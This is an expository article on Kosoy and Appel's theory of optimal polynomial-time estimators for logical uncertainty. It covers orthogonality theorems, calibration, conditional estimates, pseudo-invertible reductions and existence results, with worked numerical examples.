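at every size K. The averages are over both the question and the random bits. If f takes only the values 0 and 1, the outputs of P can serve as probabilities, and the quantity on the left is their average Brier score.

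The function ε can depend on Q, so an estimator may catch up with simple rivals at small sizes and with complicated ones only at much larger sizes. But a single ε covers a family of rivals that run the same program within the same limits and differ only in their advice. This is because the program is itself a rival within those limits when it is given, at each size, the advice of whichever member does best there. The ε that works against this rival works against every member of the family.

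Allowing more advice admits more candidates for P but also stronger rivals, so it does not simply make the definition stronger or weaker. The most useful results concern estimators that use little or no advice but match rivals that use a lot.

Even for yes-or-no questions, the outputs are not quite probabilities. The definition allows values below 0 and above 1, although replacing these with 0 and 1 respectively never increases the error. More seriously, an output of exactly 1 does not guarantee that the answer is yes. Kosoy and Appel mention that a logarithmic score, under which the penalty for false certainty is unlimited, might fix this, but they say it creates other difficulties.

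The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) partly funded the research and announced it in December 2016. The announcement, *New paper*, stresses that an estimator assigns probabilities to a whole family of questions, not to a single question. If D draws uniformly from the k-digit numbers, changing an optimal estimator's output on 7614829 to 0.99 would leave the estimator optimal, because that number comes up only at k = 7. Logical inductors have the same weakness, since they remain logical inductors if their prices are changed on any finite number of days.

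### Errors that no efficient test can predict

The other form of the definition concerns the pattern of an estimator's errors. Consider an efficient algorithm S, within the limits Γ, that receives the question and the estimate and returns a number between fixed bounds. The estimator P is F♯(Γ)-optimal, or ♯-optimal for short, if for every such S the absolute value of

E[(P(x) − f(x)) × S(x, P(x))]

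belongs to F. In other words, no efficient function of the question and the estimate has more than a tiny correlation with the error. ("Correlation" here just means this average product, without the usual rescaling.)

Kosoy and Appel interpret this as a game. An adversary looks at a question and the estimate, then bets that the estimate is too high (positive S) or too low (negative S). The size of S is the stake, and the adversary wins the stake times the error if right and loses that amount if wrong. In market terms, the adversary sells S shares in "the answer is yes" at a price of P(x) and gains P(x) − f(x) on each. A logical inductor's traders build up their gains over many days, while this adversary makes one bet on a random question for each question size, and the average gain must be tiny.

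The adversary S needs to be given the estimate only if the estimator P uses random bits, because otherwise S could compute the estimate by running P. When P does use random bits, S receives P's output but not the bits themselves.

An analogy with geometry gives a reason to expect the two forms to agree. The point on a plane nearest to a point above it lies directly below that point, so the line between them is perpendicular to every line in the plane. We can treat functions as vectors, with E[fg] as the inner product of f and g. If the efficient functions formed a plane, the efficient function nearest to f in mean squared error would be the one whose error is perpendicular, or orthogonal, to every efficient function. The analogy is loose, since a randomised algorithm isn't even a function of x, but it explains why Kosoy and Appel call the results below orthogonality theorems.

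### From small errors to unpredictable ones

In the earlier example with the numbers from 1 to 20, one person always announces 0.4. An adversary who can tell odd numbers from even ones bets that this estimate is too high (S = 1) on even numbers and too low (S = −1) on odd ones. On average, the estimate is 0.3 too high for even numbers and 0.3 too low for odd ones, so the correlation between S and the error is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 × S from the estimate gives the conditional expectations, 0.1 for even numbers and 0.7 for odd ones. This lowers the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.15, a drop of 0.3².

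The same correction works in general. Suppose that S always lies between −1 and 1, and that its correlation with the error is c = E[(P − f)S]. Then the estimator P − cS has squared error

E[(P − cS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2c² + c²E[S²] ≤ E[(P − f)²] − c²,

because E[S²] is at most 1. A test with a correlation of 0.1 therefore leads to an improvement of at least 0.01. Conversely, if no efficient rival can improve on P by more than ε, then c² is at most ε, and |c| is at most √ε.

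This argument is incomplete, because P − cS counts as a rival only if an algorithm can obtain c, which varies with the size and may be hard to compute. Advice can supply a good enough approximation. Subtracting tS, for any t between c/2 and c, still lowers the error by at least ¾c², so the advice only has to give the sign of c and the right power of 2. For example, if k is 1,000 and we can ignore any correlation below 2^(−1000), the exponent is at most 1,000 and fits in ten bits, and the sign takes one more.

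Let √F be the set of square roots of the functions in F. By Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 2.1, every F(Γ)-optimal estimator is also √F♯(Γ)-optimal if √F contains a function ζ, nowhere greater than ¼, for which Γ allows about log log(1/ζ) bits of advice. Here ζ is the level below which correlations can be ignored. Logarithmic advice is enough to satisfy the condition for every fall space.

The loss of a square root is unavoidable in general. Adding 1/√k to every output of an estimator with the smallest possible error raises its squared error by only about 1/k, so the shifted estimator is still optimal if F allows errors of that order. But an adversary who always bets that the estimate is too high gains about 1/√k on average. When k is 10,000, the excess error is 0.0001 and the adversary's gain is 0.01.

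For negligible errors, the square root makes no difference, because the square root of a negligible function is also negligible. Advice is also unnecessary. Suppose that some test S had a correlation above 1/k^d in absolute value at infinitely many sizes. Its sign would be the same at infinitely many of them. If the sign is positive, subtracting S/k^d from P lowers the squared error at those sizes by at least 1/k^(2d), and if it is negative, adding S/k^d does the same. This improvement is not negligible, so P would not have been optimal. The program doesn't need advice to supply d, because d is a fixed number that can be part of the program.

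### From unpredictable errors to small ones

Theorem 2.2 goes in the other direction and has no conditions on advice. Every F♯(Γ)-optimal estimator is F(Γ)-optimal. To prove it, take any rival Q and expand its squared error around P:

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] − 2E[(P − f)(P − Q)].

We can assume that Q is bounded, since cutting off its extreme values does not increase its error. The difference P − Q can be computed efficiently from the question and the estimate, so we can take it as the test S. The last term is therefore small, and the middle term can't be negative, so the error of P exceeds that of Q by at most a function in F.

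If Q were noticeably better than P, the adversary could use Q to win the game by betting that P's estimate is too high whenever Q's is lower and too low whenever Q's is higher. The ♯ form is more convenient in proofs because the expression inside it is linear in the error, so bounds for two estimators can be added without the cross terms that squared errors produce.

### Changing the weights

An estimator can do well on average over all questions and still do poorly on a few of them. The definition gives some protection against this. Suppose an efficient algorithm picks out a subset of the questions, and consider an estimator that uses Q on that subset and P everywhere else. It cannot beat P by more than ε, and the whole difference between them comes from the subset. So P is also nearly the best on the subset, but the allowance for error is now ε divided by the subset's probability. This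 is 100ε for a subset with probability 1%, and for a subset with probability 2^(−k) it may be too large to guarantee anything.

Kosoy and Appel extend this to weights that vary continuously by considering every threshold above which a rival might switch from P to Q and averaging over the thresholds. The threshold is part of the advice, so the advice must be long enough to specify a number with an error in F. For errors of order 1/k, that takes about log k bits, more than the log log k bits that Theorem 2.1 requires. With this much advice, an optimal estimator remains optimal when someone with limited computing time changes how often each question comes up, as long as the change does not put nearly all the weight on questions that used to be very rare.

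### A bit that no efficient algorithm can guess

Proving that an estimator is optimal is hard because one must show that no other efficient estimator does better. Cryptography provides a case where this is possible and the optimal estimator is as simple as it could be. Let f be a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output, and let x and y be random k-bit strings. The estimator is given f(x) and y, and the question is whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. For example, if x is 1011 and y is 0110, then y has 1s in the second and third positions. In those positions x has a 0 and a 1, so the answer is yes.

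This bit is a hard-core predicate by a theorem of Goldreich and Levin. A person with unlimited time would have an error of 0, while the constant estimate ½ has an error of (½)² = ¼ on every question. Kosoy and Appel prove that ½ is nevertheless an optimal estimator, with a negligible allowance for error, among algorithms with polynomially many random bits and no advice.

The proof turns a better estimator into a better guesser. Suppose Q had an error of 0.24. We could clip its outputs to between 0 and 1 and guess "yes" with probability equal to the output. If q is the average clipped output on some question and b is the correct bit, the guess is wrong with probability |q − b|. The average of |q − b| is at most the square root of the average of (q − b)², which is at most √0.24, or about 0.49. The guesser would be right at least 51% of the time, which is impossible for a hard-core predicate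 when k is large.

In the full proof, the improvement can shrink as k grows. If Q has an error of at most ¼ − a/k^d for infinitely many k, where a and d are positive constants, then the guesser is wrong with probability at most

√(¼ − a/k^d) ≤ ½ − a/k^d,

since the graph of the square root lies below its tangent at ¼. (Rounding adds an error of about 2^(−k), which makes no difference.) The guesser would beat chance by an amount that is not negligible, so no such Q exists.

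An algorithm that guessed correctly 51% of the time would also provide a test S whose correlation with the error of the constant estimate ½ is 0.01. Correcting the estimate with this test would give 0.51 when the guess is "yes" and 0.49 when it is "no". This would reduce the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.2499, a drop of 0.01², as in the general calculation.

This version of the theorem compares ½ only with estimators that take no advice, because the usual definition of a one-way function requires only that uniform algorithms fail to invert it. If algorithms with polynomial advice also fail to invert f, then ½ is optimal among estimators with polynomial advice too. The result complements pseudorandomness, since an optimal estimator gives the average values that an efficient observer should expect from a process that only looks random.

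### From predictor schemes to estimators

Kosoy developed the theory in forum posts before the 2016 paper. An early sketch of a similar idea appears in the comments on *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, a 2015 post announcing a MIRI survey. The commenter wanted the best efficiently computable probabilities for problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs. One such problem is whether a sentence φ has a formal proof of length at most k. If a is the probability that φ has such a proof and b is the probability that "not φ" has one, the commenter would give φ the probability a/(a + b). With a = 0.03 and b = 0.01, φ gets a probability of 75%, even though there is probably no proof that short of either φ or "not φ".

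The first version of the theory called its algorithms optimal predictors. They were for yes-or-no questions, and both they and the algorithms they were compared with were families of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, with a separate circuit for each question size. Such families are equivalent to polynomial-time algorithms with polynomial advice. *Optimal predictors and propositional calculus* used the predictors' outputs as probabilities for logical combinations of statements, but noted that concrete examples would be interesting. That post relied on *A complexity theoretic approach to logical uncertainty (Draft)*. A reader of the draft worried that the problems that have optimal predictors might include nothing of interest, and asked whether they included anything like calculating the digits of π. The hard-core predicate theorem partly addresses this worry, if one-way functions exist.

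An optimal predictor's error could exceed a rival's by only a negligible amount. *Quasi-optimal predictors* also relaxed this condition, allowing any difference that tends to 0, and gave an example, based on a one-way function, of a problem that has a quasi-optimal predictor but no optimal one. Under the weaker condition, some theorems needed a constant bound where a polynomial one had been enough. A lemma in the appendix is an early version of the orthogonality theorems.

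*Optimal predictor schemes*, also from 2015, covered both kinds of predictor with a general definition of an error space, later renamed a fall space. It also introduced the separate parameter for computing resources. A reader asked how quickly those resources had to grow with the size of the question for the excess error to tend to 0. The reply was that no rate of growth guarantees this, and that only an average of the excess error over many levels of resources has to tend to 0. That September, Kosoy (2015) found a smaller error space for which similar existence theorems hold, described in *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes*.

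*Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, posted in March 2016, replaced the circuits with algorithms that have separate limits on random bits and advice, and covered questions with numerical answers. The label "(poly, log)" meant polynomially many random bits and logarithmic advice, a notation that the later paper's growth spaces generalise. The paper calls predictors "estimators". Kosoy was the paper's sole author in 2016, and Appel joined for the 2019 revision.

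## How far optimal estimates obey the laws of probability

To be called probabilities, an estimator's outputs should match frequencies, add up over mutually exclusive events, and multiply over independent ones. A small error alone is not enough. Kosoy and Appel prove a version of each law for optimal estimators. These versions hold only up to a small error and on average over the questions, and most need conditions that ordinary probability does not.

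### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% to 80% likely happen about 70% to 80% of the time. For example, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 60 people a probability in that range of being married, about 42 to 48 of them should be married.

Let P be an optimal estimator for a quantity f, and let α be the probability that its estimate on a random question falls between a and b. According to Corollary 3.1 of the 2016 paper, there is a function ε in the fall space such that the average of f over those questions lies between

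a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α).

If the estimates in the interval are too high by c on average, a rival estimator can subtract c from each of them and lower the mean squared error by αc². No rival can lower an optimal estimator's error by more than about ε, so c is at most about √(ε/α). The corollary assumes enough advice to specify c up to an error in the fall space.

Suppose ε is 0.0001. If half of all estimates fall in the interval, the bias is at most about 0.014. If 1% do, it can be as large as 0.1, and if one in ten thousand does, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. An optimal estimator could be wrong every time it outputs 90%, provided it gives that estimate on no more than one question in ten thousand, because this adds at most 0.000081 to its error, which is less than ε.

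Calibration on intervals takes little knowledge. Announcing 40% for every number from 1 to 20 is perfectly calibrated, but it ignores the difference between odd and even numbers. The corollary follows from Theorem 3.1, which is stronger. The theorem gives the same bound on the bias over any group of questions that an efficient algorithm can pick out, so an optimal estimator has to be calibrated on the odd numbers and the even numbers separately.

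### When someone else chooses the questions

An optimal estimator stays optimal, with the same amount of advice, when an efficient algorithm W changes how often each question comes up. If W multiplies each question's probability by a weight between 0 and a fixed bound, and the results are then rescaled, the new allowance is ε divided by the average weight (Corollary 2.1). For ♯-optimal estimators, whose errors no efficient test can predict, no advice is necessary.

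The person choosing the weights must have no more computing power than the estimator's rivals. If the friend in the license-plate bet had factored the numbers beforehand and bet only on composite ones, 24% would have been a bad estimate. Similarly, ½ is the optimal estimate for a hard-core predicate, but someone who knew the answers could ask only the questions whose answer is yes. The estimate ½ would then have a squared error of ¼, while a constant estimate of 1 would have none. The corollary doesn't cover this case because computing the weights W would require computing the predicate.

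### Uniqueness and additivity

Theorem 5.3 shows that two ♯-optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average, provided that nearly all of the problem's questions have at most polynomial length. If P and Q are the two estimators, then E[(P − Q)²] belongs to the fall space. An average squared difference of 0.0001, for example, means that the two differ by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of questions.

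To prove this, take the difference P − Q as the test. Since neither estimator's error correlates with any efficient test,

E[(P − f)(P − Q)] and E[(Q − f)(P − Q)]

are both small. Subtracting one from the other leaves E[(P − Q)²]. It therefore makes sense to speak of "the" probability that an efficient reasoner should give to most questions, though not to any particular one.

Additivity is even easier to prove. If P₁ and P₂ are ♯-optimal for two mutually exclusive events, then P₁ + P₂ is ♯-optimal for the event that either happens. The error of the sum is the sum of the errors, and a test that correlates with neither error does not correlate with their sum. The same argument works for any fixed weighted sum, so if the events can overlap, subtracting a ♯-optimal estimate for both happening from P₁ + P₂ gives a ♯-optimal estimate for at least one happening. If the estimators are optimal only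 in the plain sense, one first has to convert them to the ♯ form, which can increase the allowance from ε to √ε.

Additivity and uniqueness together limit the Dutch books that a bookmaker can make. Suppose that one ♯-optimal estimator prices a ticket on "yes" and another, separately designed, prices a ticket on "no". The sum of the two prices is a ♯-optimal estimate of the tickets' total payoff, which is always $1. The constant $1 is also a ♯-optimal estimate of that payoff, so by uniqueness the prices add up to nearly $1 on most questions. The bookmaker may still find individual questions on which they add up to, say, 84 cents, but an efficient bookmaker cannot make more than a tiny average profit.

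A conjunction should also never be more probable than either of its parts. Separately designed estimators can break this rule on some questions, but only by a small amount on average. Kosoy and Appel show that the estimator for "A and B" remains ♯-optimal if we lower its estimate to the estimate for A wherever the estimate for "A and B" is higher.

### Conditional probability by two routes

There are two natural ways to define the probability of A given B for a reasoner with limited time. One is to divide the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B. The other is to restrict the questions to those for which B is true and find an optimal estimator of A under this new distribution. The two agree by definition in ordinary probability, but here their agreement is a theorem, because the second estimator is optimal for a different problem.

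In the license-plate bet, the estimate that the number is prime was about 0.237 before rounding. Suppose that a reliable friend now says that the number has no factor below 100. Among numbers that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide, a fraction of about

(1 − 1/7)(1 − 1/11)(1 − 1/13) … (1 − 1/97) ≈ 0.451

have no such factor. All seven-digit primes are among them, so the conditional estimate is 0.237/0.451, or about 52%. Someone who had only ever seen numbers with no factor below 100 would arrive at the same figure by counting how many of them are prime.

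Let β be the probability of B. By Theorem 3.3, if the estimates of "A and B" and of B are both ♯-optimal with errors of order ε, their ratio is a ♯-optimal estimate of A for the questions on which B holds, with errors of order ε/β. One has to cut off ratios outside the range of possible answers, including those with a zero denominator. Conversely, by Theorem 3.2, multiplying an estimate of B by a conditional estimate of A gives a ♯-optimal estimate of "A and B" with errors of order ε, even if the conditional estimate has errors of order ε/β.

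The proof of Theorem 3.2 shows where β comes from. Write A and B for the truth values, P_B for the estimate of B and P for the conditional estimate of A. Then

P_B × P − B × A = (P_B − B) × P + B × (P − A).

On the right, (P_B − B) × P is the error of one estimator multiplied by an efficient function, so it has almost no correlation with any efficient test. The term B × (P − A) equals the error of the conditional estimator when B is true and zero otherwise. B is true a fraction β of the time, which cancels the division by β.

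If the allowed error is of order 1/k and B also has probability 1/k, then ε/β does not shrink, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the conditional estimate. If the allowed error is negligible, the theorem still applies when the probability of B is as small as any fixed power of 1/k.

### Multiplying independent events

In ordinary probability, two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. If we used that definition here, the multiplication rule would be trivially true. Informally, two questions should count as independent if learning the answer to one doesn't help an efficient reasoner with the other. Kosoy and Appel do not define this kind of independence in general, but Theorem 3.4 covers one case where it clearly holds.

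Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the same question x. The product of a ♯-optimal estimate of f₁ and a ♯-optimal estimate of f₂ is a ♯-optimal estimate of f₁f₂ if two conditions hold. First, f₁ depends only on an easily extracted part of x, π(x), and is estimated from that part. Second, given π(x), an efficient algorithm can generate random complete questions with that part, each with an unbiased estimate of f₂. Someone estimating f₁ could then produce as many solved examples of f₂ as they liked, so being told f₂(x) would not help them.

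An efficient algorithm can generate questions together with their answers, even when no efficient algorithm can solve the questions. Kosoy and Appel compare this to an exam, where the examiner knows the answers without being any cleverer than the students. For example, given a one-way function f, the examiner picks x and a random string y, computes f(x), and records the answer, which is whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. The students see only f(x) and y.

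Suppose the examiner sets two such problems with separate random strings, and let b₁ and b₂ be the hidden bits (1 for yes, 0 for no). If f never maps two different inputs to the same output, the optimal estimate of each bit is ½. The examiner's method supplies solved examples of the second problem, so the theorem applies, and the optimal estimate of the probability that both bits are 1 is ½ × ½ = ¼. Its mean squared error is ¼ × ¾ = 0.1875.

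If the examiner asks about the same bit twice, "both bits are 1" means that the bit is 1, so the right estimate is ½. An estimate of ¼ would have an error of 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The condition on solved examples fails because the part of the question that determines the first bit is now the whole question. An algorithm would have to find the hidden bit from f(x) and y to supply a solved example containing that part.

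Combining these rules gives the probability that exactly one of two independent bits is 1, which is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. For the examiner's two bits, this is ½. For two bits with estimates of 0.6, it is 0.48, which is closer to ½ than either estimate. For ten such bits, the probability of an odd number of 1s differs from ½ by only about 0.00000005. Kosoy and Appel note the similarity to Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem in complexity theory that combining many slightly predictable bits in this way produces a bit that is very hard to predict.

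Theorem 3.4's condition for multiplying estimates is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the examiner uses a single x with two random strings y₁ and y₂. Generating solved examples would then require finding x from f(x), so the theorem does not apply. But b₁b₂ = (b₁ + b₂ − c)/2, where c is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. This c is a hidden bit of the same kind, defined by x and the string with 1s where exactly one of y₁ and y₂ has a 1. All three bits have an optimal estimate of ½, so by additivity the estimate for b₁b₂ is (½ + ½ − ½)/2 = ¼, as if b₁ and b₂ were independent.

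### Estimates under a false condition

A conditional estimator is an algorithm, so one can run it even on questions for which the condition is false. In classical logic, reasoning from a false condition would be pointless, because a false statement implies everything. If a hidden bit is 0, then "if the bit is 1, the ticket pays $10" and "if the bit is 1, the ticket pays $3" are both true. Theorem 5.3 doesn't constrain the estimates in this case either, since it guarantees that two conditional estimators agree only on questions for which the condition holds.

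Theorem 5.4 extends the agreement to the other questions if the condition is hard to predict. Let B have probability β, and let R be a ♯-optimal estimate of B that is at least cβ on every question, for some c > 0. Then the average squared difference between any two ♯-optimal conditional estimators P and Q, over all questions, is of order ε/(cβ). The proof uses (P − Q)² as a test. Since the error of R does not correlate with it, the average of R(P − Q)² is nearly the same as the average of (P − Q)² counted only where B is true. This second average is small, and R is at least cβ everywhere, so the average of (P − Q)² over all questions is small too.

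Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the examiner's hidden bit is 1 and $2 if it is 0. If we count the payout only when the bit is 1, the estimate is ½ × $10 = $5. Dividing by ½ gives a conditional estimate of $10 on every question, including those where the bit is 0. Here R is ½ throughout, so c = 1, and any other ♯-optimal conditional estimator must also give about $10 on nearly every question. More generally, if an efficient algorithm computes f correctly whenever the condition is true, the conditional estimate also agrees with that algorithm's output on most questions where the condition is false. An earlier forum post, *logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes*, proved a similar result and called it stability on counterfactual conditions.

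There is no such agreement if the condition is easy to check. An estimator for "x is odd" can output 0 on every even number, so there is no positive c, and the theory doesn't determine how likely 12 would be to be prime if it were odd. The estimates also depend on the reasoner's computing power. Someone who has time to find the hidden bit and sees that it is 0 has no reason to prefer $10 to any other figure. So these estimates describe what an efficient reasoner cannot rule out, and it's doubtful that they describe what would really have been the case.

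This matters for a proposed use in decision theory. An agent comparing its possible actions has to consider what would follow from the ones it will not take, and the theorem applies only if the agent cannot predict its own choice. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* describes a drawback of ensuring this by having the agent reason with a weaker predictor. In its example, a bonus sometimes makes one of the actions better. A stronger predictor would correctly predict when, but the agent has to compare its actions using the weaker predictor's imperfect estimate of the bonus. The post suggests a way to combine the two predictors when the bonus is suitably independent of the choice.

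### Carrying an estimator from one problem to another

Complexity theorists compare problems by reductions. A reduction efficiently translates each question of one problem into a question of another with the same answer. In the average-case theory, the translation must also not turn typical questions into rare ones. An algorithm that solves the second problem can then be used to solve the first.

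This is not enough for optimal estimators, because the translation can throw away useful information. Take an easy version of the examiner's problem, in which the students see x itself. Replacing x with f(x) translates it into the hard-core problem, with the same answers and exactly the right distribution. The optimal estimate for the hard-core problem is ½, with an error of ¼. That estimate is not optimal for the original problem, where an efficient algorithm can count the 1s and make no errors.

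Kosoy and Appel therefore require reductions to be pseudo-invertible. There must be an efficient algorithm that takes a translated question and samples from the original questions that translate into it, with the right probabilities up to a small average error. It need not recover the specific question that was translated. Any rival estimator for the original problem then yields a rival for the translated problem, which samples a matching original question and runs the first rival on it. If an estimator is optimal for the translated problem, no such rival beats it noticeably, so translating a question and then applying the estimator is optimal for the original problem.

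A reduction can also use random bits and preserve the answer only on average. One then translates the question many times and averages the estimates. With n translations the sampling error is of order 1/√n, so 10,000 translations reduce it to about 0.01. The theorem requires this error to belong to the fall space. The fall space therefore cannot contain only negligible errors, because a polynomial number of translations cannot make 1/√n negligible.

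A problem in a class is complete if every problem in the class reduces to it. Kosoy and Appel adapt a standard construction to construct a complete problem for SampNP under pseudo-invertible reductions. SampNP consists of the problems in NP whose questions an efficient algorithm can generate with the right probabilities. Each question in the complete problem contains two programs, a time limit k and a string x. Both programs are random strings of bits. Running one of them for k steps on further random bits produces x. The other checks x, and the question is whether some string of k bits makes it accept x within k steps.

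The reduction from a particular SampNP problem to this one puts the problem's own sampling and checking programs in front of x, pads them with random bits, and sets k high enough. Reading off x inverts the reduction. Questions that begin with these two programs are a small part of the complete problem, but their share does not shrink as the questions get larger, so the result on reweighting applies. An optimal estimator for the complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in SampNP, if the allowances for error and advice are suitable. But the guarantee is only asymptotic. If the two programs have 100 bits each, a random string begins with them with probability 2^(−200), and the bound on the error grows by a factor of about 10⁶⁰.

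## When optimal estimators exist and how to compute them

The definition of an optimal estimator does not guarantee that every problem has one, and it is hard to prove that a particular estimator is optimal, except in cases such as the hard-core predicate. Kosoy and Appel prove two existence theorems. By Theorem 5.1, every distributional estimation problem has an optimal estimator if algorithms may use logarithmic advice. By Theorem 5.2, no advice is needed if an efficient algorithm can generate random questions together with their answers.

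### The best short program as advice

For given j and k, the advice is the program of at most log k bits that has the smallest mean squared error when run for k steps on every question of size j. The estimator runs this program for k steps on each question it receives. A best program always exists because there are only finitely many of this length, so the theorem holds for any problem, including whether a random j-bit program ever halts.

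The estimator is fast only once it has the advice. Finding the advice for k = 2^20 means comparing about 2 million programs, and for 100-bit questions the comparison requires the answers to all 2^100 questions. For the halting problem, no algorithm can supply the advice for every j and k, because when k is large enough the best program is a complete table of the answers.

The advice can be longer than log k bits, or somewhat shorter, as long as a polynomial increase in k can double its length. The theorem requires this because rivals may use several times as much advice as the estimator does at the same k. Squaring k doubles log k, but it only adds 1 to log log k and leaves a constant unchanged, so the theorem does not cover advice of length log log k or constant length.

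### Why the theorem needs a special fall space

Rivals may also use more time than the estimator, since k² and k³ steps are both polynomial. Suppose that questions of size j take 2^j steps to answer and that a shorter calculation gives no information about the answer. For j = 40, the estimator's error is ¼ until k reaches 2^40 and zero from then on. A rival that runs for k² steps has no error from k = 2^20. So for every k between about a million and about a trillion, the estimator's error is larger by ¼. Neither an allowance of order 1/k nor a negligible one, which is smaller still, can cover this gap for every j.

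The fall space defined earlier for these theorems can, because it only requires the sum of ε(j, k)/(k log k) over k to be at most M log log p(j), for some constant M and polynomial p. In the example, the weights 1/(k log k) between 2^20 and 2^40 add up to about 0.48, so the gap adds about 0.12 to the sum.

The proof that the excess error always fits within this limit is a telescoping argument. Fix j, and let e(k) be the estimator's mean squared error. Leaving aside a few extra bits and steps, a rival that uses k² steps and twice the advice is one of the programs available to the estimator at k². The rival's error at k is therefore at least e(k²), and the estimator's excess error is at most e(k) − e(k²). Along the chain k, k², k⁴, k⁸ and so on, these differences cancel:

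[e(k) − e(k²)] + [e(k²) − e(k⁴)] + [e(k⁴) − e(k⁸)] + … ≤ e(k) ≤ ¼.

The last step holds for yes-or-no questions because a short program can always output ½. The excess therefore exceeds 0.01 at no more than 25 points in the chain.

The weights combine all such chains into one sum. Squaring maps the gap between k and k + 1 to the range from k² to (k + 1)², which contains about 2k numbers. Each of these has weight 1/(k² log k²), which is the weight of k divided by 2k, so together they weigh as much as k. The weighted sum over all k therefore cancels as a single chain does, leaving only the errors between the starting point and its square.

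For a rival that takes k^c steps, the remaining range runs from the starting point to its c-th power, and its weight is proportional to log c. A rival's time can also depend on j. For example, j³k² is at most k^c if c = log(4j³), so log c is log log(4j³). This is why log log p(j) appears in the limit.

### How weak the guarantee is

If k starts at 1,000, squaring it 25 times gives a number with about 100 million digits. The theorem therefore allows the estimator to be 0.01 worse than a rival with k² steps at every k from 1,000 up to a number of that length.

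The fall space also treats as negligible any error that quasi-polynomial time can remove. A running time is quasi-polynomial if it is at most 2^((log j)^m) for some fixed m, such as j^(log j). Suppose that questions of size j take j^(log j) steps to answer, and that an estimator outputs ½ until k reaches that number and the right answer afterwards. Its errors contribute about 0.24 log log j to the sum, which is within the limit, so the estimator counts as having no error. When j is 1,000, j^(log j) is about 10^30, and the estimator gives no information about the answer at any k below that. Kosoy and Appel call this "complete certainty". If the answers took 2^j steps, the sum would be about 0.12 log j, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log log p(j). *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* likewise concludes, for an earlier version of the theorem, that the remaining uncertainty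 reflects the gap between quasi-polynomial time and the time it takes to solve the problem.

The theory does not yield the 24% estimate for the license plate, because testing a number for primality takes only polynomial time. Getting that estimate would require restricting algorithms further. Kosoy and Appel suggest the class NC, which contains the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly, but they do not pursue the idea.

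### Learning from solved examples

Theorem 5.2 replaces the advice with a search. It applies to samplable problems, for which an efficient algorithm can generate random questions with approximately the right probabilities, each with an estimate of its answer that is correct on average. The examiner of the previous section could multiply two random primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 3, already knowing the answer from having chosen the primes. It is also easy to write down a random logical formula, but doing so does not reveal whether some assignment of truth values satisfies it.

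Kosoy and Appel compare samplable problems very roughly to NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems in which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that are quick to check. The comparison works because the random choices that produce a question also prove its answer. In the example, the two primes prove the answer, whether it is "yes" or "no".

The algorithm has four steps. The numbers are for k = 2^20, with constant factors set to one.

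1. Generate (log k)² = 400 random questions with their answers.
2. List every program of at most log k = 20 bits. There are about 2.1 million.
3. Run each program for k steps on each of the 400 questions, and calculate its average squared error.
4. Take the program with the lowest average, run it for k steps on the new question, and output the result.

Step 3 takes 400 × 2.1 million × 1.05 million steps, or about 9 × 10^14. At a billion steps per second, it takes about ten days to choose a program that runs in a millisecond. The total is about 2k²(log k)² steps, which is polynomial in k, but the programs are very short, since twenty bits is only two and a half bytes. To include programs of 100 bytes, k would have to be 2^800.

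The samples must rank the programs correctly, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that they don't. If squared errors lie between 0 and 1, the chance that a program's average over n samples is too low by more than δ is at most e^(−2nδ²), and the same bound holds for being too high. Kosoy and Appel's proof uses a margin of δ = 1/√(log k), which is 0.22 for k = 2^20. With 400 samples, the chance that any of the 2.1 million averages is off by more than this is less than one in ten billion.

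A margin of 0.22 is too large to be useful, however. The chosen program's error could exceed the best one's by about twice that, or 0.45, while always answering ½ never gives an error above 0.25. Being 99% sure of choosing a program within 0.01 of the best would take about 400,000 samples, and step 3 would then take 28 years. In the theorem, the margin shrinks as k grows. More samples would shrink it sooner, but they would require more random bits, and the theorem covers some cases in which fewer than polynomially many are available.

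The sampler's answers can be noisy. Suppose the right estimate for some question is 0.7, and the sampler returns 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. A program that outputs q has an average squared error of (q − 0.7)² + 0.21 on these samples. The 0.21 is the same for every program, so it does not affect which program has the lowest error.

When k is large, the chosen program is nearly as good as the best one, and the telescoping argument from Theorem 5.1 completes the proof. The resulting estimator needs only as much advice as the sampler. If the sampler is uniform, the estimator is too, and it still matches estimators that receive logarithmic advice, because the search includes programs containing every possible advice string of that length.

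### Levin's universal search and agnostic learning

Leonid Levin's universal search also runs every program. It is for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a number. It runs the programs in parallel, giving each n-bit program about 2^(−n) of the time, and stops when one produces a solution that passes the check. Apart from the time for checking, it takes at most about 2^n times as long as the fastest n-bit program that works.

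Unlike Levin's search, an estimator has no way to check an answer to a new question, so Kosoy and Appel's algorithm judges programs by their record on questions whose answers it already has. Levin's search runs until it finds a correct solution, whereas the estimator always stops in polynomial time, and its answer may be a probability near ½.

Choosing the program with the least error on a sample is called empirical risk minimisation in statistical learning theory. In agnostic PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner sees solved examples and must, with high probability, find a rule nearly as good as the best in some fixed class. "Agnostic" means that the learner does not assume that any rule in the class is correct. For a finite class, the number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Here the rules are programs of at most log k bits, so the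 logarithm of their number is about log k, and (log k)² examples are enough once k is large. This estimator generates its own examples instead of getting them from the world as an ordinary learner does, so it learns only what it could in principle have computed.

### Problems with no uniform optimal estimator

Some problems have no optimal estimator unless algorithms may use advice. Suppose that all questions of size k have the same answer h(k), which is 0 or 1. For example, h(k) might be 1 if the k-th program on some list halts and 0 otherwise.

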